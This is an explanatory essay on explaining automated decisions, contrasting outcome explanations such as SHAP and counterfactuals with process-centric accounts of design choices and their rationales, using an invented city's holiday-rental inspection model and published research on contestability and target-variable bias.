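# Explaining automated decisions by how the system was designed: process-centric explanations and recorded design rationales

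## What each kind of explanation explains

An automated decision is a decision about a person that an organisation makes wholly or partly by computer. Banks screen loan applications this way, employers sort CVs, and city governments choose which addresses to inspect. These decisions usually rely on a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in records of past cases and uses them to score new ones. People who lose out often want to know why, and that question has two quite different answers.

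An *outcome explanation* is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular person. A *process-centric explanation* is an account of the choices a system's builders made and their reasons, written for the people the system affects. If a bank turns down a borrower, an outcome explanation might be that two missed payments pushed her risk score over the bank's limit. A process-centric explanation might be that the bank counts missed payments from the last five years, and that its staff considered counting only two years but chose five because older defaults still helped to predict new ones. She could know either explanation without knowing the other.

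In this invented example, a city receives 1,000 reports a year of homes let illegally to tourists and has the staff to inspect 200 of them. A model gives each report a score between 0 and 1, and the city inspects the 20% with the highest scores, which puts the threshold for inspection at 0.60. One owner's home scores 0.64, so an inspector visits her.

Real cities have built systems much like this. Amsterdam's entry *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals* in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register describes a model that ranked reports from neighbours and rental platforms so that a limited number of inspectors could start with the most likely cases. The city now lists the model as out of use. The Hague also has an entry, for a system that selects tourist lets for inspection.

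### From policy goal to inspection

Amsterdam's goal was to protect a limited stock of housing, which it did partly by capping holiday letting at 30 nights a year and four guests at a time. A model can't be trained directly on that goal, so the builders have to pick a *target variable*, the measurable quantity that the model learns to predict. Suppose that the invented city picks "an investigation of this address ended in a finding of illegal letting". This is close to what the city cares about but not the same, because a let that nobody reported has left no file, and an owner who cleared out the guests in time counts as innocent. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite several well-known cases where the measured quantity came to differ from the intended one, including a health system that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for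 how much care they needed.

The city could have chosen to predict something else, such as the number of nights over the limit or the nuisance to neighbours. This makes the target a *discretionary choice*, meaning that more than one option was defensible and neither the law nor the facts determined which one to use.

Someone then decides which data to use and how far back to go. Amsterdam used five years of cases, plus population and building records. Another choice is which facts about a case become *features*, the inputs that the model sees. Amsterdam's included the street code, the floor area, the residents' dates of birth and whether the person who reported the address had stayed anonymous. Someone also chooses the type of model. Amsterdam's was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, and its builders had to decide how many layers the trees should have.

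In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) separate *intentional* design choices, such as the class of model, from *conventional* ones, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is during training), and *arbitrary* ones, such as the random seed used to start training. A different seed may well give an equally accurate model that scores some people differently, even though nobody had a reason for choosing the seed they used.

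Freiesleben and colleagues also formalize how all this leads to a decision. Let *y* be 1 if the owner let her home illegally and 0 if she did not. Ideally the city would inspect exactly when *y* = 1, but it cannot observe *y*. It can observe features *x*, so the best available policy would be to inspect when *p*(*x*) > τ, where *p*(*x*) is the probability that someone with those features is letting illegally and τ is the threshold. But the city doesn't know *p* either. It has an estimate *q*, learned in training, and the features *z* as recorded in its files, so it inspects when *q*(*z*) > τ. For the owner, *q*(*z*) = 0.64 and τ = 0.60.

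Each of these substitutions can go wrong. The owner may be innocent but have a home that resembles those of guilty people. The model may have estimated the probability badly, or a clerk may have entered the wrong street.

Freiesleben and colleagues call the choice of τ an ethical decision, because it settles how many mistaken decisions the organisation is willing to make. In the invented city, the number of available inspections set the threshold, and nobody asked how sure the city should be before sending an inspector. If the council paid for 300 inspections, the threshold would drop, and an owner with a score of 0.55 might get a visit even though nothing about her had changed.

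How people use the score is also a choice. In Amsterdam, the model affected the order in which staff handled reports. A supervisor and an enforcement officer were responsible for establishing whether anyone had broken the rules, using a preliminary inquiry, a field visit and a discussion of the file. To keep staff from trusting the model too much, the city also appointed someone to monitor the algorithm and how it operated.

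### Explaining the outcome

The most common kind of outcome explanation is *feature attribution*, which divides a score among the input features. A popular method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), starts from a base value, normally the average score, and adds a positive or negative contribution for each feature to reach the score for a particular case. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives a credit example with a base of 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, giving a risk of 0.8, which is over the bank's limit.

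Where do the contributions come from? Suppose that only two inputs move the owner's score, her street and the fact that the reporter was anonymous. (These are the two that weighed most in a mock explanation that Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, wrote for interviews with people who let out their homes.) SHAP compares the model's output with a feature present and with the feature absent, where "absent" means that the method fills the gap with values from other reports and averages the results. Say the model gives these scores:

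| What the model knows about the report | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.35 |
| The street only | 0.50 |
| The anonymity only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.64 |

The street adds 0.15 when it comes first and 0.19 when it comes after the anonymity, an average of 0.17. The anonymity adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.14 when it comes after the street, an average of 0.12. Adding both averages to the starting value of 0.35 gives 0.64. With more features, the method averages over every possible subset of the others.

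Even an outcome explanation depends on design choices, such as which reports the city compares hers with. The street is the largest factor when the comparison includes all 1,000 reports, but it contributes nothing when the comparison includes only reports from her own street. In that case the base becomes 0.50 and anonymity accounts for the remaining 0.14, assuming that her neighbourhood has its normal share of anonymous reports. Neither answer is wrong, because they answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the baseline as a modelling choice and argues that the real fault is failing to state which one was used. SHAP also introduces some noise because it usually works from a random sample of background cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) identifies this sampling as one reason that repeated runs can explain the same prediction differently.

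The other common kind is the *counterfactual explanation*, which describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. The owner might be told, "If the reporter had given a name, your home would have scored 0.44 and we would not have inspected it." This drop of 0.20 is bigger than the 0.12 that SHAP attributed to anonymity, because SHAP compares her case with reports in general, some of them also anonymous, while the counterfactual compares it with one in which the neighbour gave a name.

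Counterfactuals are easy to produce and understand, but there are always several. For example, the owner of the holiday let might also have been spared if it had been on a different street. Which change counts as the smallest depends on how one measures similarity between cases, and Huang and Grote doubt that any measure suits every context. They also point out that which counterfactuals are useful depends on the purpose. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to hear about things she can't change, such as race or age, while someone planning a second loan application needs to hear about things she can. The owner of the holiday let can't change her street or how her neighbours behave.

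A counterfactual would let her prove less than it seems, according to Freiesleben and colleagues. There might be a flat across the landing that matches hers in every recorded respect, except that the person who reported it left a name. It scores 0.44, and the city doesn't inspect it. If leaving a name should make no difference, the city has made the wrong decision about one of the two flats. But the mistake may be about the other flat, since perhaps both deserved an inspection. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even when a person's sense of what should matter is correct, a conflict between it and a counterfactual shows only that the model errs somewhere near that person's case, which is true of most models.

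Both kinds of outcome explanation vary the facts of the case and hold the system fixed. The owner may well want to know instead whether the city would have picked her if it had left the street out of the model or trained it on a different target. She can't learn this from explanations that change only the facts in her file.

### Explaining the process

Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) named this other kind of account a process-centric explanation in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a short vision paper that sets out a concept and an agenda but reports no experiment. They define it as an explanation of the choices people made while developing and deploying the system, and of their *rationales*, or reasons, for those choices. Its intended audience is the people the system helps to make decisions about, or their legal representatives.

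Process-centric explanations differ from existing documentation in both audience and content. Dataset and model creators already write datasheets (structured descriptions of a dataset) and model cards (the same for a model), but mainly for one another and for those who will use their products. "Data-centric explanations" are written for ordinary people and cover such things as who collected the training data, how much of it there is and whom it represents. Yurrita and colleagues still consider these only descriptive. A process-centric explanation would add why the builders chose that data source and what harm the choice might do, for instance to a group that the data leaves out.

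The two accounts of the owner's inspection might look like this side by side. The reasons, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| | Outcome explanation | Process-centric explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Your home scored 0.64. The average is 0.35. | The score predicts whether an investigation would end in a finding of illegal letting. We chose this because we have records of such findings. We have none of lets that nobody reported. |
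| The street | Your street added 0.17. | We kept the street as an input because past violations cluster by street. We considered dropping it, since it also reflects who lives where, but without it the model found fewer violations. |
| The anonymous report | This added 0.12. With a named reporter your score would have been 0.44. | We accept anonymous reports because neighbours may fear a quarrel. We let the model see the anonymity because it helped to predict how investigations ended. |
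| The threshold | Your score was above 0.60. | We can inspect 200 of 1,000 reports. We considered drawing some of the 200 by lot and decided against it, because we expected to find fewer violations that way. |

The middle column lets the owner check facts, such as whether the city got her street right and whether the report was really anonymous. The right-hand column gives her something to argue with. She might answer that violations cluster by street because inspectors have always gone to the same streets, and that the model has merely learned that pattern.

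Amsterdam's register entry contains some of both columns. It says that staff could see from SHAP which factors had raised or lowered a score, and it gives a reason for using a random forest, which is that a fairly complex model can approximate reality closely. It lists the street code and the reporter's anonymity among the data but gives no reason for using either. Amsterdam left the form's "Considerations" field blank. The Hague wrote there that inspectors would need too much time to match rentals to licensed addresses by hand, which is a reason for having a system but not for choosing a particular design.

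Leslie (2019) had already drawn a similar-sounding distinction, between the transparency of the process and the transparency of the outcome, in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*. This was a guide for the British public sector from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In May 2020 the institute and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, built the same distinction into joint guidance, which is not a statutory code. Leslie and Briggs (2021) later condensed the guidance into a workbook, *Explaining decisions made with AI*. In the guidance's section on content, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, an outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a specific decision, much as above. A *process-based* explanation demonstrates that the organisation "followed good governance processes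 and best practices" in designing and using the system.

A process-based explanation offers evidence of good conduct. The invented city might use one to assure the owner that it checked its training data for gaps, ran a pilot, taught its inspectors not to rely on the score and put a named official in charge. All of this could be true, and she would still not know why her street counts against her. Yurrita and colleagues instead want material for disputing the design choices themselves, including those the builders made carefully.

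In practice the two overlap. The ICO asks organisations to state which formal definition of fairness they adopted "and why", and to look for bias in how they turned their objectives into target variables. An organisation that did this thoroughly, and published it in plain language, would have most of a process-centric explanation. The terminology can be confusing, because the ICO uses "rationale explanation" for an account of the reasons behind a *decision*, whereas Yurrita and colleagues use "rationales" for the reasons behind a *design choice*.

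Yurrita and colleagues describe three levels of obstacles that keep organisations from recording these reasons and sharing them. At the individual level, people who build models often don't notice that they are making choices. A data scientist who deletes odd-looking records as outliers may think of it as tidying up, even when the records belong to a minority. Training might help, and so might software that keeps versions of the data and tracks how each transformation affects measures of fairness. At the level of negotiation, people with different jobs bargain over much of the system's design, starting with what problem the model should solve. Engineers need charts and reports that their non-engineer colleagues can follow if those colleagues are to have a real say. At the level of governance, teams work under deadlines and business pressures, so they are unlikely to keep reflecting on their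 choices unless the organisation gives them time, support and incentives.

Even perfect notes would leave work to do. Yurrita and colleagues add that someone must decide what people are allowed to contest, present the material in a form they can use, and test whether it helps them.

### Explanation, justification and contestability

Explanation, justification and contestability are easily confused. An *explanation* describes how a decision or system came about, and it is good only if it is true. A *justification* gives reasons why the decision or system is acceptable under some norm, such as a law or a standard of fairness. *Contestability* is how open a decision or system is to challenge and correction by the people it affects.

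Tajouri and colleagues show how much an explanation and a justification can differ. A justification may appeal to a norm that played no part in the design. If the city's lawyers discovered, a year after the launch, a statute that favours targeting by street, they would have a respectable justification for the street code, but the statute would not explain why the builders included it. Conversely, "we used the street because it was already in the file" may be a true explanation without justifying anything. Yurrita and colleagues call the reasons in a process-centric explanation a justification, the "why" that goes with the technical "how", but it seems safer to class those reasons as explanation and leave open whether they are any good.

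A description of the model's behaviour may not be enough to contest a decision. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) regard explanations as a precondition for contesting a decision but note that a counterfactual will rarely be enough to challenge one in court. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) hold that people who contest decisions need transparency about the rationale as well as the system.

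How much design information the owner needs depends on how broadly contestability is defined, and researchers disagree about this. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink and colleagues (2022) describe a contestable system as one open to human intervention throughout its life, including while people are still designing it. On that view, the owner has a legitimate interest in the street code. Huang and Grote prefer a narrower definition, in which contestability means giving a person information she can use to demand that someone revoke or review a past decision about her. They think whether the model is fit for use at all is a question of justification, which experts should answer on everyone's behalf because few affected people have the statistical training to assess it.

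The narrow view still allows some design information. Huang and Grote accept information from outside the model's internal logic because some errors start there. Suppose the owner learns that the score predicts the findings of past investigations, and she remembers that inspectors once wrote up her whole building by mistake. She now has grounds for asking the city to look again, which she would not have found in the 0.17 for her street.

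## Deciding which explanation a case needs

The owner of the holiday let could ask the city for the facts in her file, the contributions to her score, or the reasons behind the design. European law gives little help in choosing among them. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that texts such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, seem to provide for explanations so that people can contest decisions, but contain no guidelines for turning that aim into system requirements. The choice therefore depends on what each kind of explanation can do for her, and scholars disagree about that.

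### Why a description of the rules may not be enough

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two complaints that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are too complicated to follow, even for someone with full access to them. It is *nonintuitive* when people can follow the rules but can't see why they would hold. Existing laws and technical methods deal almost entirely with inscrutability. Even if those methods worked perfectly and gave the owner a short, correct and readable list of every rule in the city's model, she would not know why the city had those rules. Selbst and Barocas argue that she might still be unable to tell whether the rules were any good.

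People usually bridge that gap by intuition, often without noticing. In one well-known case, a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had learned that asthma *lowered* a patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because asthmatic patients watched their breathing, went to hospital sooner and got quicker treatment. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that the rule is a bad guide to a patient's risk, so a description of the rule was enough. If the model had linked the risk to skin cancer instead, doctors would have had no explanation for the link and couldn't have said whether it was an artefact of the data or a discovery.

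People can also too easily find a story that makes a model's behaviour seem sensible. Researchers found that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background of the photographs, which seems plausible because wolves live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas discovered that they disagreed about which of the two animals had appeared in the snow, and a story linking huskies to snow would have sounded just as plausible.

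When a rule has no intuitive explanation, one could keep or forbid it by default, without finding out whether it is a good rule. Engineers tend to keep any rule that isn't obviously wrong, while some legal scholars would forbid any rule that can't be explained intuitively, at least where it hurts a protected group.

Selbst and Barocas would instead ask how the rule came about, and they illustrate this with an imaginary lawsuit. A lender scores applicants partly on their social media data, and journalists discover that the model disproportionately turns down black applicants. In court, a lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. She can answer only that the two are correlated in the data. If the law required an intuitive link, the lender would lose. But the engineer may have records showing that her team built the model with and without the social media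 data, and that including it narrowed the racial gap. Or the records may show that more intuitive features predicted just as well but were extremely expensive to collect. A court could weigh either reason, but could not find it by inspecting the model. Selbst and Barocas don't think either reason would automatically win the case, and they find cost harder to judge.

Some of what needs justifying is how a model's predictions are used, which a description of the model doesn't cover. With the same model, one lender might reject everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50%, while a credit union might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender might use the predictions to find people who will put up with an excessive interest rate.

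Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, turn this idea into a list of things an organisation should publish: the system's goals and the constraints on them (value transparency), how it translated those goals into something measurable (translation transparency), and how well the system did on which tests (performance transparency). The organisation should also prove that it applied the same rules to everybody (consistency transparency). Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. If the vendor maximised the share of correct classifications, it treated letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Security experts can object to that choice once the vendor has published it.

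A counterfactual holds the system fixed, so it gives the public nothing of this kind to argue about. Loi and colleagues add that it can mislead in both directions. A system that discriminates through postcodes may not have race among its inputs, in which case no counterfactual will mention race. And an applicant may learn that she would have got the loan had she been white, which sounds damning even if the developers included race to even out the model's errors between groups. One has to look at many decisions to tell such situations apart.

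Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, treats giving reasons as part of accountability. An accountable organisation owes reasons for its system's design and operation to the people it makes decisions about, and it may face a sanction if they find those reasons inadequate.

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer's *A framework to contest and justify algorithmic decisions* (2021) applies the demand for justification to individual decisions. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe the formal framework, people contest a decision by appealing to norms, and an interactive tool called Algocate generates evidence for and against the decision. The city might cite a norm of inspecting the likeliest offenders first, and the owner might answer with a norm of treating complaints alike regardless of who made them. The framework requires more than a design history, because a reason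 counts only if some norm backs it. Kolarova and Schmude want something similar for affected people. The framework is also hard to build because, as Freiesleben and colleagues object, somebody would have to write out all the norms in logical form and rank the arguments by strength.

### The case for explaining the outcome

None of this helps the owner much if she isn't letting her home illegally. The city may have chosen every input with care, recorded its reasons and published them, and still have sent an inspector to the wrong home. Zerilli notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that someone who wants to challenge or appeal a decision needs to know how the system reached that particular decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu ask for more. They argue that fairness, trust and contestability depend less on openness about an algorithm's workings than on what they call justifiability,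 the algorithm's ability to provide an understanding of why its decision is *correct*. Both kinds of explanation struggle to meet that standard, because neither the history of the system nor a contribution of 0.17 from her street shows that she broke the rules.

Loi and colleagues answer that a wrong decision can still be just. They borrow this idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that if a society's institutions are just, the shares people end up with under them are also just. By analogy, if a system has good goals, achieves them well enough and treats everyone by the same rules, all its decisions are justified, including those based on false predictions. Someone who asks for an exception is asking the organisation to be inconsistent. As an example, Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allots scarce treatment by lottery, until the person in charge recognises the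 head physician's son and gives him the treatment without a draw.

Unlike the son, the owner wants the city to look at evidence, such as a tenant's year-long lease, rather than waive its rule as a favour, and any other owner could have the same chance. Loi and colleagues also worry that the system would no longer achieve its goals if everyone could have an exception on request, but the city gains nothing by inspecting a home that breaks no rules. Their argument may well show that the city doesn't wrong her by relying on a good but fallible model, but it doesn't show that the city may refuse to hear her, because a just procedure can include an appeal.

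Knowing how a rule came about doesn't tell us whether it is a good rule either. The city's staff might have kept anonymity as an input out of laziness, and it might be an excellent predictor anyway. Or a committee might have debated it for months and got it wrong. Selbst and Barocas partly concede this. They say that one can condemn the predatory lender without referring to its credit-scoring model, and presumably one can also do so without knowing who built the model and why. They also expect some rules to remain hard to understand even when developers document them well. But a design history does provide evidence. If the team tried the model without anonymity and recorded the result, an adviser acting for the owner can check that result and point to an alternative the team had already built.

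### What an outcome explanation can prove

Huang and Grote (2026) and Freiesleben and colleagues (2026) each consider possible grounds for a challenge, and both are fairly pessimistic about how far the owner could get with an outcome explanation alone.

Counterfactuals are most useful for detecting discrimination. If an applicant would have got an interview had only his race been different, Huang and Grote think he has a basis for demanding a review, even if some smaller change would also have got him one. But someone has to test the right counterfactual. A black woman might have been rejected even if she had been white or had been a man, but got the interview if she had been a white man. Checking every combination of changes takes three counterfactuals for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten, if each characteristic has one alternative value. An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals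 to send also has an incentive to choose harmless ones.

Counterfactuals can also help someone whose case is unusual. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that flags a man as at risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, but he has thalassemia, which tends to leave him with too much iron. Once he learns that the model would not have flagged him if he weren't vegan, he can argue that the link between veganism and fatigue doesn't apply to him, if he knows how his diet and thalassemia affect iron levels.

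Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals a poor tool for finding mistakes in the record. A mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her will spot the error only if the bank happens to send her a counterfactual about that ratio. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is right. For challenges on other grounds, they suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask.

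Freiesleben and colleagues set a stricter requirement, which is evidence that should make the organisation reverse the decision by its own standards. A counterfactual doesn't provide such evidence, as in the example of the flat across the landing. They prove similar results for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the system's behaviour around one case, and for Anchors, which looks for a few facts that almost guarantee the same decision in similar cases. They accept three kinds of evidence: an error in the file that would reverse the decision if corrected, relevant facts that were missing from the model's input, and *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models give different predictions for the person.

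The argument from predictive multiplicity uses simple arithmetic. Suppose the city rebuilds its model 100 times, varying choices such as the random seed, and 70 of the models would send an inspector to the owner while 30 would not. Then 30 models are wrong about her if her recorded facts warrant an inspection, and 70 are wrong if they don't. A model drawn at random from the hundred therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, and the city can't dismiss this unless it has a reason to think its own model is better than the rest.

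The two papers differ mainly over what counts as success. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues want enough to overturn the decision. Huang and Grote's narrow definition of contestability leaves out the choice of target variable. Freiesleben and colleagues take the organisation's goals and threshold as given, and they acknowledge that their standard becomes problematic when the training data reflect past bias. Both frameworks therefore offer little to an owner who objects to the target or the threshold, and she needs an explanation of how the system was designed.

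### Five faults in the inspection system

One way to choose an explanation is to ask who would be treated differently if the city fixed the fault. If only the owner would, she needs the facts of her case. If other people would too, somebody needs to know how the city built the system. The table applies this test to five possible faults, each in an otherwise sound system.

| Fault | What exposes it | What hides it | Remedy |
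|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong floor area on file | The file itself, or an outcome explanation that includes the recorded value | A process-centric explanation of why the city uses floor area | Correct the entry and score the report again |
| Implausible weight on anonymous reports | An outcome explanation for the weight, a process-centric one for its source | An outcome explanation that compares her only with other anonymous cases | Test the weight and, if it is spurious, rebuild the model and rescore everyone |
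| Target that reflects where inspectors used to go | A process-centric explanation of how the city labelled past reports | An outcome explanation, and accuracy figures that use the same labels | Relabel the data, inspect some addresses by lot, rebuild |
| Threshold set by staffing | A process-centric explanation of the threshold | An outcome explanation, which takes the threshold as fixed | A decision by the council on how sure the city should be |
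| Plain chance error | Neither, only new evidence or the inspection itself | Both, since everything in them is correct | Hear her evidence, clear her, leave the model alone |

**Floor area.** Suppose that floor area also affects the owner's score, and that a clerk typed 140 square metres instead of 40. With the right figure she would score 0.52 and avoid inspection. If an attribution listed only "floor area: +0.10", she would not see the mistake. She would notice it only if the city printed the 140 as well. A good process-centric explanation could even distract her from the typo by giving the city's reason for using floor area, perhaps that large homes attract groups of tourists. If the error instead came from a building register that gives the whole building's area for every flat, the problem would be the city's choice of register, and correcting only her entry would leave her neighbours'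 entries wrong.

**Anonymous reports.** An anonymous report adds 0.12 to her score, which seems odd because one would expect named reports to be more reliable. It is just as easy to invent a reason for it, such as neighbours hiding their names from the most intimidating landlords. The history of the data would help here. Suppose the city trained the model only on reports that led to an investigation, and staff used to investigate an anonymous report only if they had also found an online advert for the address. The anonymous reports in the data would then be unusually strong, and the model would have learned to treat anonymity itself as a bad sign, much as the hospital's model learned to treat asthma as a good one.

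The city can test this by checking how often anonymous reports without an advert turn out to be true. If the weight is spurious, it has distorted the score of every anonymous report, so fixing only the owner's score would be unfair to the others. Her score may still be above the threshold after the rebuild.

Suppose instead that the city trained the model on all past reports, with a target that counted a report as false unless an inspection had found a violation. Canal Street and Mill Street had 100 reports each, and half the reports on each street were true. Inspectors checked 80 of the reports on Canal Street and 20 on Mill Street, chosen without regard to how strong they looked. They found 40 violations on Canal Street and 10 on Mill Street, so the model learned rates of 40% and 10%, although the true rate on both streets was 50%.

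An owner on Canal Street hears that her street added 0.17. This describes the model accurately, but it makes the inspectors' old habits look like a fact about her neighbours. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the fault, because the test cases are labelled the same way. Among the disclosures that Loi and colleagues ask for, the performance figures would look fine. Only an honest account of how the city translated its goal into labels would reveal the problem.

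The city could then drop the reports that nobody investigated, which gives the correct 50% for both streets. This works only because the inspectors had not favoured the stronger reports, whereas the staff in the case of the anonymous reports had. The city could also choose some inspections at random, so that future data cover every street properly. It rejected this option, but an owner who reads the process-centric explanation can ask it to reconsider.

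With staff for only 200 inspections, it makes sense to start with the highest scores, but the resulting threshold of 0.60 looks like a standard of proof that somebody chose. Let *a* be the harm of a needless visit, *b* the harm of a missed violation, and *p* the probability that a home is in violation. Inspecting the home has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a* and leaving it alone has an expected harm of *pb*, so inspecting is better when *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*). A threshold of 0.60 therefore suits a city that considers a needless visit 1.5 times as bad as a missed violation. With money for 300 inspections, the threshold might fall to 0.50, which suits a city that considers the two equally bad, even though nobody's view of either harm has changed.

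A counterfactual about her home will not reveal this issue, and retraining the model will not solve it. The council has to decide how sure the city should be before it sends an inspector. It might set a minimum score for a visit, even if that leaves some inspectors with time to spare. This owner may gain nothing from that change, since her score of 0.64 could still be above the minimum.

**Chance.** If the scores are accurate probabilities, 36 of every 100 homes that score 0.64 have innocent owners. This owner may be one of them even though her file is correct, the weights are sensible, and the city chose both the target and the threshold well. Rebuilding the model a hundred times might not help her, since every version could produce the same result. Her best hope is a fact that the model was never given, such as the tenant's lease. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the city should take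 such a fact into account, and they prove that, for ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Sometimes no such fact exists when the decision is made. Their example is a loan applicant who would later have won the lottery and repaid, although all the evidence was against him.

In that event only the visit can clear her, and the city should make sure that the inspection doesn't count against her next time. Altering the model because of one such case would be a mistake. Publishing the 36% figure would still do some good, since owners would know that protesting is reasonable and inspectors would know not to assume guilt when they arrive.

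At first, neither the owner nor the city knows which of these faults is present, if any. It makes sense to start with what is easiest to check, so the city's letter might list the recorded facts, show how much each contributed to her score, and invite her to correct them or add evidence. Not every letter needs to include the design reasons, and many owners may not want them. But the city has to have them ready for anyone who asks, because one persistent owner, or an adviser acting for several, could uncover a bad target that affects every home in the city.

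## Finding the design choices and measuring which ones matter

Before the city can prepare reasons for its design choices, its staff need to know which choices they made. A complete list would be too long to use, so they have to find the discretionary choices and then work out which ones change who gets inspected.

### How a target takes shape

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how a company chose a target variable. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American firm whose subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Its staff agreed that a lead was good for a dealer if that dealer was likely to finance the purchase, but few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the staff turned to credit scores. They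 had scores for about 100,000 people, but as ranges such as 476–525, and different suppliers used different, overlapping ranges. Business analysts then said that, according to market research and some word of mouth, people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. The task became predicting whether someone's score was above 500, which also spared the data scientist much of the work of reconciling the ranges.

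Each step had a sensible reason, usually related to the data the company had. Together, though, the steps meant that the company was now predicting whether a person's score was above a cutoff, not which dealer would lend to her. Someone with a score of 480 now counted as a poor lead for every dealer, even if one of them would have financed her. Passi and Barocas found that staff rarely thought explicitly about ethics when they redefined the problem in these ways.

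The model did little better than chance, and the company halted the project. A business analyst later explained the failure by describing how hard it was to tell one kind of low score from another, a problem that arose only with the last version of the target. Interviews held at the end of a project may therefore cover only the final design, so it helps to ask for old meeting notes and abandoned code as well.

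*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known evidence that the choice of target can change who gets help. It examines the commercial model mentioned earlier, which American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, with cost as a proxy for need. The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients and did not use race as an input. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, they had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients.

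The researchers then trained their own models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. In a separate simulation, the researchers kept the original scores but gave places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier White ones until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The first pair of figures measures the effect of the target more directly, although people often quote the second pair as that effect.

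Even the form of the prediction target can affect who is selected. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes research on choosing taxpayers to audit, in which models that predicted the amount of misreported tax selected very different people from models that predicted whether the amount exceeded a limit.

### Making the list

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, observe that developers make some choices, such as the type of model, after weighing the options. They make others knowingly but without considering an alternative, such as taking the logarithm of income because that is common practice. Other choices go unnoticed, such as moving the threshold after launch because of an outside constraint.

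Experts overlook choices too. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) cite a review of 59 studies that used the COMPAS data, records about criminal defendants that are a standard test case in fairness research. In 38 of the studies, the researchers had dropped some subgroups of a protected attribute such as race. After dropping or merging groups, 53 studies had only two groups left. A city's data team under a deadline is unlikely to be more careful than these fairness researchers.

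The team can make its own list by following the data from the policy goal to the inspector's visit and asking at every step what else it could have done. The table shows this for the invented city.

| Stage | A choice the team probably discussed | A choice it may not have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the problem | Predict findings of illegal letting, or nights over the limit | Rank only the reports that neighbours send in, and ignore homes that nobody reports |
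| Selecting data | Train on five years of cases, or two | Drop reports whose address does not match the building register |
| Preparing data | Include the street code, or leave it out | Fill in a missing floor area with the average |
| Training | Use a random forest, or a simpler model | Keep the software's default settings and random seed |
| Testing | Decide how accurate the model has to be | Split the reports at random, so that two reports about one building can land on both sides |
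| Using the scores | Inspect 100, 200 or 300 homes | Break ties by the date of the report |

The items in the right-hand column take some investigation to find. The team can count the rows before and after each step, and if 1,000 reports go in and 940 come out, someone should find out what happened to the other 60. The team can also look up the default value of every setting that the code doesn't specify. It also helps to ask people in different jobs separately, because an inspector may know that a blank floor area usually means a houseboat, while the data scientist sees only a missing value to fill in.

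The team can then cross out whatever the law or the facts dictated. For each remaining item, it should name at least one alternative that a competent colleague would defend. If nobody can think of one, the item probably doesn't belong on the list, but it is worth asking someone outside the team before removing it.

### Building every version

A team can find out which choices on a long list matter by running a *multiverse analysis*, which means building the system under every combination of the listed options and seeing how much the results vary. Psychologists introduced the method when many published findings in their field failed to replicate, and Simson and colleagues adapted it to the fairness of automated decisions.

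Their test case was a model that uses American census data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. They varied nine choices:

- which of race and sex to leave out of the inputs (4 options)
- which racial groups to drop from the training data (5)
- whether to rescale numerical variables (2)
- how to group ages (4)
- how to group incomes (4)
- how to turn categories into numbers (2)
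- which type of model to use (4)
- how to split the data into a training set and a test set (4)
- where to put the threshold (3)

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 combinations, and Simson and colleagues computed a result for each.

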